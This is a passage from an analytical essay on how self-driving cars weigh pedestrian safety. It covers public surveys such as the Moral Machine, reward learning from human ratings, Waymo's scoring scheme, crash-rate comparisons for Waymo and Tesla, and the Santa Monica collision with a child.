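The multiplier method that Li and Okhrin used to limit risk could enforce this. Li and colleagues suggest fairness constraints for detectors too, but have not tried them. Alone, the constraint on yielding has the same flaw as the equality term of Geisslinger and colleagues, since a policy can meet it by treating one group worse. A policy that yields to groups A and B at the invented rates of 60 and 45 percent could comply by yielding to both 45 percent of the time. A developer can prevent this by adding a minimum rate for every group. Raising group B's rate to 60 percent then means 15 more stops in every 100 encounters with that group, which delays passengers by 75 seconds in total if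 each stop takes five seconds.

Most of these remedies also need labels for the people in the training or test images, if only to check whether the remedies worked. The licence for NVIDIA's open recordings bans such labels, so a developer who relies on those recordings would have to run the check on other data or in simulation.

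## Surveys and ratings of what people want cars to do

Someone has to set a minimum yielding rate or decide how much weight to give harm to pedestrians, and one way to do so is to ask people. Psychologists have surveyed the public about hypothetical crashes. Developers more often ask trained raters to score or compare planned paths, and some then use those ratings to train a driving policy.

### Approving of a car and buying it

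Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of people in the United States for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. Participants imagined a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and judged whether it should protect its passengers or minimise the number of deaths.

In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many pedestrians it would save, and in the second survey only 23 percent approved when it would save just one.

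Participants were much less keen to own a car that minimised deaths. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that minimised deaths and 50 for one that protected its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else's car to minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers.

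A government could require all cars to minimise deaths, but participants disliked that too. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. The researchers warn that the rule could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars. Whether it would depends on how much safer the cars are and whether people's purchases would match their answers. Nobody could buy such cars in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that opinions on such a new issue may change.

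### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, used an online game to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In a typical scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the player chooses whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

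Players see 13 dilemmas in a session. Twelve of them test six features of the possible victims, two dilemmas for each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The game also varies whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. To isolate one feature, Awad and colleagues average over all the others. For age, they calculate

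Δ = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old) = 0.49

Players had to spare one of two groups, and they spared the younger one about three times in four. Their three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They only slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and territories with French influence. The preference for saving the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one, where players also strongly preferred to save women. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were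 more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

The players chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries' populations. A very large sample makes the averages precise but does not correct for this self-selection. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word. They add that the game is unrealistic because it presents everyone's identity and who will die as certain.

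### Adding an option to treat people equally

Players of the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore gender or age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered with 2,352 people, sampled to resemble the American and British populations. One group faced the original kind of forced choice, and their answers largely matched the Moral Machine's results. For example, 87.7 percent chose to save women over men. The other group could also choose to treat both lives equally, and 97.9 percent did so when the choice was between men and women. Equal treatment was the most popular answer on every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

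The Moral Machine team objected to the wording in a reply published with Bigman and Gray's article, because the first two options mentioned killing while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second survey, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender.

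The reply also reported answers from 585,531 players who had set sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the middle position meaning indifference. The most common answer for gender and fitness was equal treatment, but most players still favoured the young. The sliders started at positions estimated from each player's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards the game's results. The answers differed most clearly from those results on social status, where players had favoured people of higher status in the game but asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

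These results are good evidence that people do not want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. The evidence is mixed on age and on pedestrians who break the law. In the reworded survey, 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues gives less weight to the safety of someone who breaks a traffic rule, and a narrow majority might accept that in principle. But the survey question was about unavoidable deaths, so the result is not evidence that people want cars to leave less room for a jaywalker in ordinary traffic.

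### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Critics compare all these surveys to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks this is the wrong model for self-driving cars. In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018), he argues that the hard questions come from everyday driving, including crosswalks and the design of the whole traffic system, and that extreme situations are a distraction. He thinks the people of a city have to agree on the answers because the answers affect all of them. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends also criticise how far accident dilemmas have dominated the debate, and they list other ethical problems, such as how the cars should interact with human drivers.

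The car in the Moral Machine's dilemmas also has an odd combination of abilities. It has no brakes, but it can steer precisely, recognise a stranger's age or social status and predict who will die. A car that could predict so well would usually have slowed down earlier, and its speed on the approach would matter more than its last-moment choice.

Nobody knows how often real dilemmas occur. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* gives a calculation by Samuel Schwartz, which applies an illustrative rate of one dilemma per 12 billion miles to the estimated 12 trillion miles people drive worldwide each year. The result is about 1,000 dilemmas a year. Even if that is right, how fast a car normally drives and when it yields would affect many more people, since drivers in the United States alone kill several thousand pedestrians a year.

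In a reply reported by Inside Science, the Moral Machine team says that a car giving a cyclist more room as it passes may move closer to oncoming traffic. Over millions or billions of passes, these small choices about how much room to leave determine whether more cyclists or more passengers die. The researchers call this the "statistical trolley problem".

Suppose a fleet passes cyclists a billion times a year. In one lane position, three cyclists and one passenger die for every billion passes. If the cars move slightly towards the centre of the road, one cyclist and two passengers die. A designer who chooses the second position saves two cyclists, but one more passenger dies, although no car ever faces a choice between two certain deaths. Vehicle designers already make choices like this. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan name an example in the title of their paper, *The Trolley, the Bull Bar,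 and Why Engineers Should Care*. A bull bar, the rigid frame on the front of some vehicles, protects the vehicle but can make a collision worse for a pedestrian.

The reply shows that everyday driving distributes deaths, but it does not show that people's answers about deaths that are certain are a good guide to everyday driving. The fleet in the example could also wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which would delay its passengers instead of putting them at more risk. Slowing to 30 km/h at the hidden crosswalk likewise delayed the passengers by 4.8 seconds and did not endanger them. Neither Bonnefon and colleagues nor Awad and colleagues asked how many seconds of delay people would accept to make a pedestrian safer. A survey about crosswalks would have to include that question and state the risk.

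### From comparisons to a reward

To train a policy on people's judgements, a developer can show raters two planned paths for the same scene and ask which is better. The usual way to turn these comparisons into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each path a score R and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the scores are equal, raters should split evenly. A network learns to produce the scores by minimising

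L = −[ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

averaged over all the comparisons, where P is the probability above and y is 1 if the rater preferred A and 0 otherwise. The network can then score paths that no rater has seen, and reinforcement learning trains the driving policy to raise the score. The formula is the same as the one for inferring values from drivers' behaviour, with raters' choices in place of drivers' actions.

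If 80 percent of raters prefer the plan that slows for the hidden crosswalk, that plan's score will exceed the other's by ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. The model learns this difference from how often raters choose each plan, and raters cannot say how much the choice matters to them. If instead eight out of ten raters imagine themselves as passengers and slightly prefer the faster plan, while the other two imagine themselves crossing and strongly prefer the slower one, the faster plan scores 1.39 higher. A policy trained to maximise this score would pass the crosswalk at full speed every time.

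The method works the same way whatever people prefer. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* because its researchers consider driving preferences inherently subjective. They set out to learn a reward for fast driving from comparisons that favoured shorter lap times. For an aggressive style, they judged policies by how well they maximised collisions. This is harmless in a game, but it shows that a reward learned from unsafe preferences will also be unsafe.

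### How Waymo's raters score a plan

Waymo has published a dataset in which raters score possible driving paths from 0 to 10. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in total, chosen for situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of driving. A rater finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. A model generates up to 64 possible paths from there, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater then picks three to score, at least one of which must be good driving.

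Each path starts with 10 points. Raters take off two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more for multiple faults. The scale is unusually explicit about the trade-off between safety and progress, but it is lenient on unsafe paths. A path with a single safety fault, such as a near miss with a pedestrian, scores 8, the same as a path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so the path with the near miss would pass by the published deductions alone.

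Raters can also see what everyone in the recording did next, which helps them spot a collision but can make caution look unnecessary. If nobody stepped out from behind the van at the hidden crosswalk, a rater may find no fault with passing at 50 km/h and take off a point for slowing down. To avoid this, Waymo could hide the rest of the recording until the rater has scored the paths.

A new plan gets its score from how close it comes to a path that a rater has scored:

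score = s × 0.1^max( max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat) − 1, 0 )

Here s is the rater's score, Δ is the distance between the two paths along or across the road, and τ is the tolerance in that direction. The score stays at s within the tolerance and falls quickly outside it. The plan's score is the best result from the three rated paths, averaged over its positions after three and five seconds, with a minimum of 4.

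For a path that starts at 40 km/h or more, the tolerance along the road is 4 metres after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five. If the best path scores 10 and stops two metres short of a pedestrian, a plan that stops three metres farther on, past the pedestrian, also scores 10. The raters would presumably give that plan a low score if they saw it, but the formula treats stopping late and stopping early alike, as the imitation loss does. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that runs someone over can also score the same as one that takes a wrong turn.

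These weaknesses matter more when developers train on the score. Poutine, which an outside team submitted, used the score as its reward for reinforcement learning and reached 7.99. AutoVLA, a similar system with a reward based on distance from the human path, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning to its reward. That is plausible, although the systems also differed in their training data. Because Poutine was trained and tested on the same formula, its result does not show that it drives more safely.

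Pedestrian encounters are one of the largest categories in the dataset. Waymo's selection criteria for them cover people who are hard to see, behave unexpectedly or do something unsafe near the car. The criteria do not include a person waiting at an ordinary crosswalk, so the scores are of little use in deciding how often a car should yield.

### Ratings of driving style

Some developers use human feedback to match a car's driving to its passengers' taste. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe TrajHF, a system developed with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They studied human takeovers to find situations where driving style matters, sorting the takeovers into classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". They then assembled 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving and trained a policy to follow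 that style.

Despite the paper's title, TrajHF does not learn its reward from comparisons. The reward is higher the closer the policy's path comes to the aggressive driver's:

R = −0.5 × d_average − 0.5 × d_final

where d_average is a measure of the distance over the whole path and d_final is the same measure at its end. People compared paths only in the evaluation. Five professional annotators looked at 199 scenes and chose which path better matched the requested style. They rated the retrained policy as good as or better than the original in 75 percent of comparisons.

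In one scene, the original policy stayed behind vulnerable road users in its lane, while the retrained policy moved into the oncoming lane to pass them as another vehicle approached. In a second scene, the retrained policy passed a vulnerable road user much faster than the original did. Li and colleagues present the first change as more aggressive and efficient. The annotators were judging whether the car drove aggressively, so their approval is not evidence that the people it passed were safe. TrajHF also scored 94.0 on the NAVSIM benchmark, but the researchers did not train that version on Li Auto's data. For the aggressive version, they report style and distance from human paths, but no collision rate.

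*From Words to Wheels* (2024) describes a system that adjusts a car's driving style to a spoken or written request. When a passenger was late for a train, the car drove faster and accelerated harder. In 72 percent of cases, participants thought its driving matched the command better than a standard car-following model's did. It is reasonable to let passengers choose a smoother or brisker ride on an empty road, but their hurry should not reduce the room a pedestrian gets near a crosswalk. Developers should therefore limit this setting to choices that affect only the people in the car.

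### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a Stony Brook University preprint, applied the Bradley-Terry method to crashes that braking cannot prevent. The system can keep the car on course or swerve left or right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and a set of rules that identified the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties in each. Separately, two students compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. The learned reward made up 70 percent of the training signal, and fixed safety constraints made up the rest.

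The policy trained on human feedback chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5 percent of test scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues report that it chose self-sacrifice instead in about half of the scenarios, because the raters had rewarded that choice. When they removed the human feedback and trained on a reward written to minimize casualties, accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent. They conclude that training on human feedback teaches a machine the ethics people practice rather than the ethics philosophers define.

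The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general, and they kept no statistics on how consistently the graders applied the rules. Human feedback may also have produced a faulty policy rather than a different moral view, which would be a simpler explanation for the low accuracy. The trained policy never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a policy that always swerved left would have been right 50 percent of the time. The researchers say that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences.

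The account of self-sacrifice is also hard to follow. The rules counted only pedestrian casualties, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to save pedestrians should usually have followed those rules. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable either. The test set had 40 scenarios, and 42.5 percent of these is 17, but no whole number out of 40 gives 90.3 percent. The experiment illustrates the risk that a reward learned from a few people will depart from its designers' goal, but it provides little evidence of what most people want from a car.

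### Whose ratings count

Developers get most of their feedback from people inside the car or people they pay. Customers give feedback when they take over the driving or choose a driving style, and they benefit from a quicker trip. Professional raters have no personal stake in the trip, but they follow the company's instructions. Waymo, for example, decides that its raters should take off two points for a safety fault. Experts can judge whether a car could have stopped in time, but their expertise does not settle how long a passenger should wait for a pedestrian.

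Pedestrians are largely missing from these surveys and ratings. None of the rating schemes described here records whether the car frightened pedestrians or whether they could tell it was going to stop. Researchers could stage crossings, as roadside researchers do with human drivers, and have pedestrians rate each approach. These ratings would have their own bias, since pedestrians don't experience the passengers' delay. Having the same people rate some trips from the car and others from the crosswalk would expose them to both the passengers' delay and the pedestrians' fear or uncertainty.

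Even in a representative survey of the public, people who mostly drive could outvote the minority who mostly walk and are most at risk. In a city where 80 percent of residents travel by car, a Bradley-Terry reward built from residents' votes could favour passengers at every crosswalk. This is a good reason to set a minimum standard of pedestrian safety first and use ratings only to choose among plans that meet it. Setting that minimum is a political decision, as Himmelreich's argument implies. Awad and colleagues likewise say that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy.

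### Stated wishes and actual driving

What people say they want from cars differs from how drivers behave. In the first survey by Bigman and Gray, almost everyone wanted cars to value men and women equally, and about 80 percent wanted them to value children and elderly people equally. The Austin drivers yielded less often to men and to people over 40. They also yielded less often to people who appeared unhoused, although most people in the surveys wanted cars to ignore social status.

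The comparison is only rough, because different people took part and the questions were about deaths rather than brief delays. Bigman and Gray point out that people often discriminate while endorsing equality. The Moral Machine's results on social status show a similar gap within one group of players, who favoured high-status people in the game but used the sliders to ask for equal treatment.

People's behaviour in simulated crashes may be closer to their stated principles. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports that choices in a virtual driving study mostly followed the principle of minimising harm. But participants in a virtual car know that nobody will get hurt and that they will not arrive late.

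Neither surveys nor driving records are reliable enough to copy without question. People answering a survey do not have to wait, so they may ask for more patience than they would accept as passengers. Driving records reflect how people act when waiting actually delays them, but also their haste and inattention. Surveys are the better guide to equal treatment, because few drivers would defend yielding less to someone for looking poor. A developer would learn more about how much delay passengers will tolerate by giving them rides in cars that yield to everyone and then asking whether they minded the wait.

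## Crash records of cars on public roads

Driverless cars have covered enough miles on public roads for researchers to compare how often they injure pedestrians with how often human drivers do. Waymo publishes the most detailed record. According to its safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and seven of their crashes had injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas. Its rate was therefore 93 percent lower, at one such crash every 39 million miles instead of one every 2.9 million.

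Seven crashes is a small count, so chance could have affected it considerably. Waymo marks the difference as statistically significant and calculates 95 percent confidence intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare events. For seven observed crashes, this method gives an interval of 2.8 to 14.4 for the true average over this distance. If the human figure of 93 is right, that interval corresponds to a reduction of 84 to 97 percent.

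Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the method in a peer-reviewed 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo reports the results as 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with injured cyclists, regardless of fault. The pedestrian figure has hardly changed since, although the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

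The record is still far too short to show anything about pedestrian deaths. GHSA projected 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, which works out to about two deaths per billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would kill 0.6 pedestrians in 271 million miles. City streets have more pedestrians than the average road, but even a rate several times higher would give only a handful of deaths over that distance.

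### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's own count comes from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The human count comes from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that its taxis use, leaving out freeways, and divides by the miles that people drove there. In outline, the benchmark for injury crashes is

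B = 1 / (1 − 0.32) × Σ_i w_i × c_i / m_i

where c_i is the number of human-driven vehicles in police-reported injury crashes in area i, m_i is the number of miles people drove there, and w_i is that area's share of Waymo's miles. The factor in front corrects for underreporting, because NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police.

The weights w_i can change the result considerably. Suppose human drivers have 1.0 pedestrian-injury crashes per million miles downtown and 0.2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.36. If Waymo does three-fifths of its driving downtown, the benchmark rises to 0.68. The adjustment is fair, since a taxi that drives mostly downtown should not be held to a standard based mostly on suburban driving. It also makes much of the result depend on a calculation that few readers will check.

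The underreporting correction matters less. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian-injury crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven are still 89 percent fewer. Location makes a bigger difference. For crashes that injured anyone, Waymo's rates were similar in Los Angeles (0.86 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human benchmarks are 2.49 and 6.71. The reduction is therefore 65 percent in Los Angeles and 90 percent in San Francisco.

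The comparison does not correct for some differences. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The benchmark also counts miles rather than encounters with pedestrians. Both crash counts leave out vehicles that touched nothing, so they omit someone who falls while jumping out of a car's way.

The definitions can also make Waymo's record look worse. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash in Los Angeles in July 2026 in which another driver hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into a Waymo. Waymo's federal report includes the pedestrian's serious injury. Because Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, a crash like this can count as a serious-injury crash for Waymo even though its car never came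 near the pedestrian.

### Outside checks

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts more easily than its benchmark. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, based on federal reports reviewed through a dashboard built at the University of California, Berkeley. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of the crashes. More than 80 percent of all the crashes caused no apparent injury. The number of crashes has grown with the fleet, but the rate has fallen from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

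Matthew Raifman, who helped build the dashboard, told the newspaper that autonomous vehicles are probably safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today". Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

The public versions of the federal reports redact locations and other details, and sceptics told the Los Angeles Times that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. Waymo publishes the report numbers, its mileage by area and its benchmark rates, so anyone can repeat the calculation, but the result still relies on Waymo's own reports and mileage. Companies seem less likely to deliberately underreport injuries to pedestrians than scraped bumpers, because an injured person can go to the police, a hospital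 or a lawyer.

### Tesla's driver assistance and robotaxis

Tesla's figures do not yield a pedestrian injury rate. The newsletter Motorhead (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla claims cars using its supervised self-driving software have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The newsletter's writer, Brad Munchen, a critic of Tesla who considers its methods lax, counted federal reports of crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was in use and airbags deployed. From January to September 2026, there were 414 off the highway, up 186 percent from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent.

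Munchen argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage. That would mean the system's safety record is getting worse, but supporting his headline would require a human crash rate from the same kinds of road. Part of the increase may come from people using the software more off the highway. The share of miles driven there rose from 36 to 42 percent in about a year, according to Tesla's safety reports.

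Airbag deployments are also a poor measure of danger to pedestrians. Airbags deploy when a car's speed changes sharply, and hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car. Cars using a driver-assistance system could therefore hit pedestrians without adding much to this count.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in the United States in which Tesla had reported that one of these systems was engaged. Redactions limit what the public can learn from federal records of such crashes, and a record that a system was on does not show that it caused the crash.

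Tesla's robotaxi service is more like Waymo's. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with a safety monitor in the car and 24 without one. The driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles by September 2026, which gives about 12 crashes per million miles, at least twice Waymo's 2026 rate. But most such crashes are minor, and Waymo's rate was much higher when its fleet was smaller. Two million miles are too few to judge pedestrian safety. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would injure 0.7 pedestrians over that distance. Tesla's cars would need to drive roughly nine million miles without injuring a pedestrian to show with 95 percent confidence that they injure pedestrians less often than human drivers do.

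| | Waymo | Tesla driver assistance | Tesla driverless robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The software | The software, with a human supervising | The software, and sometimes a remote operator |
| Roads | City streets, without freeways | Highways and other roads | Robotaxi service areas |
| Main figure | Crashes with any injury | "Major collisions" | All reported crashes |
| Result | 93% fewer injured pedestrians than the benchmark | One-ninth of the human rate, by Tesla's account | 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles |

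Supervision is the biggest obstacle to comparing the two companies. If a Tesla fails to brake for a pedestrian and its owner stops the car in time, no crash enters the record. The crash rate therefore reflects the software and the owner together, and could be low even if the software often failed. A taxi company can also inspect every car it owns, whereas Tesla has to find out about crashes in cars that belong to other people.

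Even the figures for driverless cars include some crashes in which a person was steering remotely. Motorhead reports that a remote operator was steering in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, and that the form did not mark this in two of them. Munchen found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Operating hours also differ. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stopped at 10 p.m. until October 2026, when the company extended service by an hour. Elon Musk said the main obstacle to later hours was the risk of running over pets that are hard to see at night.

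### A model of how people avoid collisions

A benchmark made from crash rates cannot show whether a person would have avoided a particular crash. To assess that, Waymo uses computer models of human drivers. The newest is the Reference Driver (ReD), which the company developed with Delft University of Technology. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, published in *Nature Communications*.

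The model first has to notice danger, and it does so with limited eyesight. It cannot measure distance or speed directly. It receives the angle that another vehicle fills in the driver's view and the rate at which this angle grows, an effect called looming. For an object of width W at distance d that is closing at speed v, the rate is roughly

φ̇ ≈ W v / d²

Below a certain threshold the simulated driver notices no growth at all, which delays the response to a vehicle that brakes far ahead.

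The simulated driver then predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle. It assumes that others will follow norms such as keeping to their lane, and drops that assumption once they break one. At each step, it compares its current plan with what is likely to happen. If the plan leads towards outcomes it is designed to avoid, the mismatch adds to a running total called surprise. The driver extends its old plan until the total passes a threshold, then searches for a new one. This delay reproduces a person's hesitation to accept that something is wrong. The simulation also includes physical limits, such as the 0.2 seconds it takes to move a foot between the pedals.

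The driver chooses a new plan by minimising a quantity called expected free energy. This means balancing several preferences: keeping up the desired speed, staying in the lane, avoiding harsh braking and steering, keeping a safe margin, and avoiding a collision or at least reducing its impact speed. The driver also favours plans that would provide information to reduce its uncertainty. The benchmark therefore involves the same kind of trade-off between speed and safety as the planners it helps evaluate.

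Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three conflicts:

- A vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. They compared the model's braking with a review of earlier experiments and with recordings of real driving in the United States and Africa.
- An oncoming vehicle cuts across the driver's lane. Here the comparison was with people in a British driving simulator.
- A vehicle from the right fails to yield and turns into the driver's path. The human data came from a Canadian simulator study.

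The model's parameters were set by hand to match people's behaviour in the first two conflicts, then left unchanged for the third to test whether the model generalises. The model closely reproduced when people responded, whether they braked or swerved, and how they carried out the manoeuvre.

All three conflicts involve only cars, so the results do not show how well the model predicts a driver's response to a pedestrian. The looming rule, if applied unchanged, would make the modelled driver notice people later than cars, because a pedestrian half a metre wide would cross the threshold at about half the distance at which a car 1.8 metres wide would. Real drivers have other cues, such as a person's sideways movement or a ball rolling into the road.

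### Waymo and its own yardstick

Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, including Johan Engström, the corresponding author, and Waymo (2026) uses the model to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes. The company therefore has an interest in the model's details, because if the threshold for surprise is set slightly higher, the simulated human brakes later and the robotaxi looks better by comparison.

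Peer review, the involvement of Delft researchers, and one test on human data that wasn't used to fit the model all limit the problem. Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* reports that Waymo will release the model under an academic licence. Outside researchers can then test it on new conflicts, but the licence excludes commercial use, which could prevent rival companies from comparing their own cars with the model.

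Waymo's description of the model also differs from the paper's. Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to what people did in studies, but Waymo calls it a benchmark of a "careful, competent" driver, which is a judgement about how people ought to drive and a standard that some regulators write into law. Typical participants in a simulator may be neither careful nor competent. Arkady Zgonnikov, a Delft co-author, told IO+ that the model could help authorities set clear and measurable requirements for manufacturers. It would do this better if someone other than a manufacturer chose the parameters and the test conflicts, and fixed both before seeing how any company's cars performed.

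### The child in Santa Monica

A collision in January 2026 shows how much depends on such a model. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal investigator, gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left with no one on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large Chevrolet ahead of it, and crossed into the Waymo's path.

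A Waymo robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph near a school. It braked but hit a child, making contact near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said she had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But if both drivers approach at 17 mph and brake at 7 m/s², Waymo's claim depends on the simulated human starting to brake just 0.3 seconds later than the car did.

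The comparison also takes the approach speed as given. For each case, the table assumes the same braking, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and a child who appears at the same distance.

| Approach speed | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops about 0.8 m short of her |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 25 mph | Hits her at about 22 mph |

Waymo's figures imply that a car going 2 mph slower could have stopped in time. The calculation is rough, because the reported speeds are approximate and the girl was moving, but it suggests that the approach speed mattered as much as the reaction. A careful human driver who saw a school, a queue of cars and children getting out might have approached more slowly.

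The NTSB has not published the car's speed as it left a 15-mph school zone before the crash, so it is unclear whether the car was speeding there. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it probably was, because the zone ended shortly before the crash site. The NTSB puts the crash about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of the zone, where the limit was 25 mph. The car had just made a turn and may still have been gaining speed. At an ordinary acceleration of 1 m/s², it would need only 6.4 metres to go from 15 to 17 mph, so it could have left the school zone within the limit.

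William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The last row of the table supports him, since a driver at the legal limit with the same reactions would probably have injured the girl badly.

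NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with young children nearby, according to *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the investigation. The agency is also examining whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits around schools. It asked the company how it maps school zones and how its cars detect groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the spaces for the answers are blank.

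Neither agency's published account includes a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary account from March 2026 gives no impact speed or probable cause, so the figures of 6 and 14 mph still come only from the company. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* mentions the NHTSA investigation but reports no outcome.

### Whether beating the average driver is enough

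The drivers in Waymo's benchmark include people who were drunk, texting or speeding. Critics can reasonably object that a machine that never drinks or looks at a phone should not get credit for beating them. The objection is stronger for pedestrians because they have no say in which cars approach them, while passengers can decide whether a robotaxi is safe enough to ride in.

Waymo replies that average drivers are the ones on the road now, so this comparison measures what changes when its cars replace them. That is the right test of whether a fleet reduces injuries. If Waymo's figures are right, pedestrians are safer even if most of the improvement comes from removing the worst drivers. The margin is also large, since a group of careful human drivers would need a pedestrian-injury rate about one-thirteenth of the average to match Waymo. Nobody knows whether any group achieves that, because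 police records seldom show how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

Waymo has also tested its system against a stricter standard, a simulated driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) placed both in reconstructions of fatal collisions. Across 16 conflicts, Waymo's system removed 93 percent of the risk of serious injury and the attentive driver removed 84 percent. This answers the objection better than the crash rates do, but Waymo's researchers ran the comparison, and 16 conflicts is a small sample. The conflicts also all began with someone else's dangerous behaviour, so the study did not measure whether the car creates danger itself.

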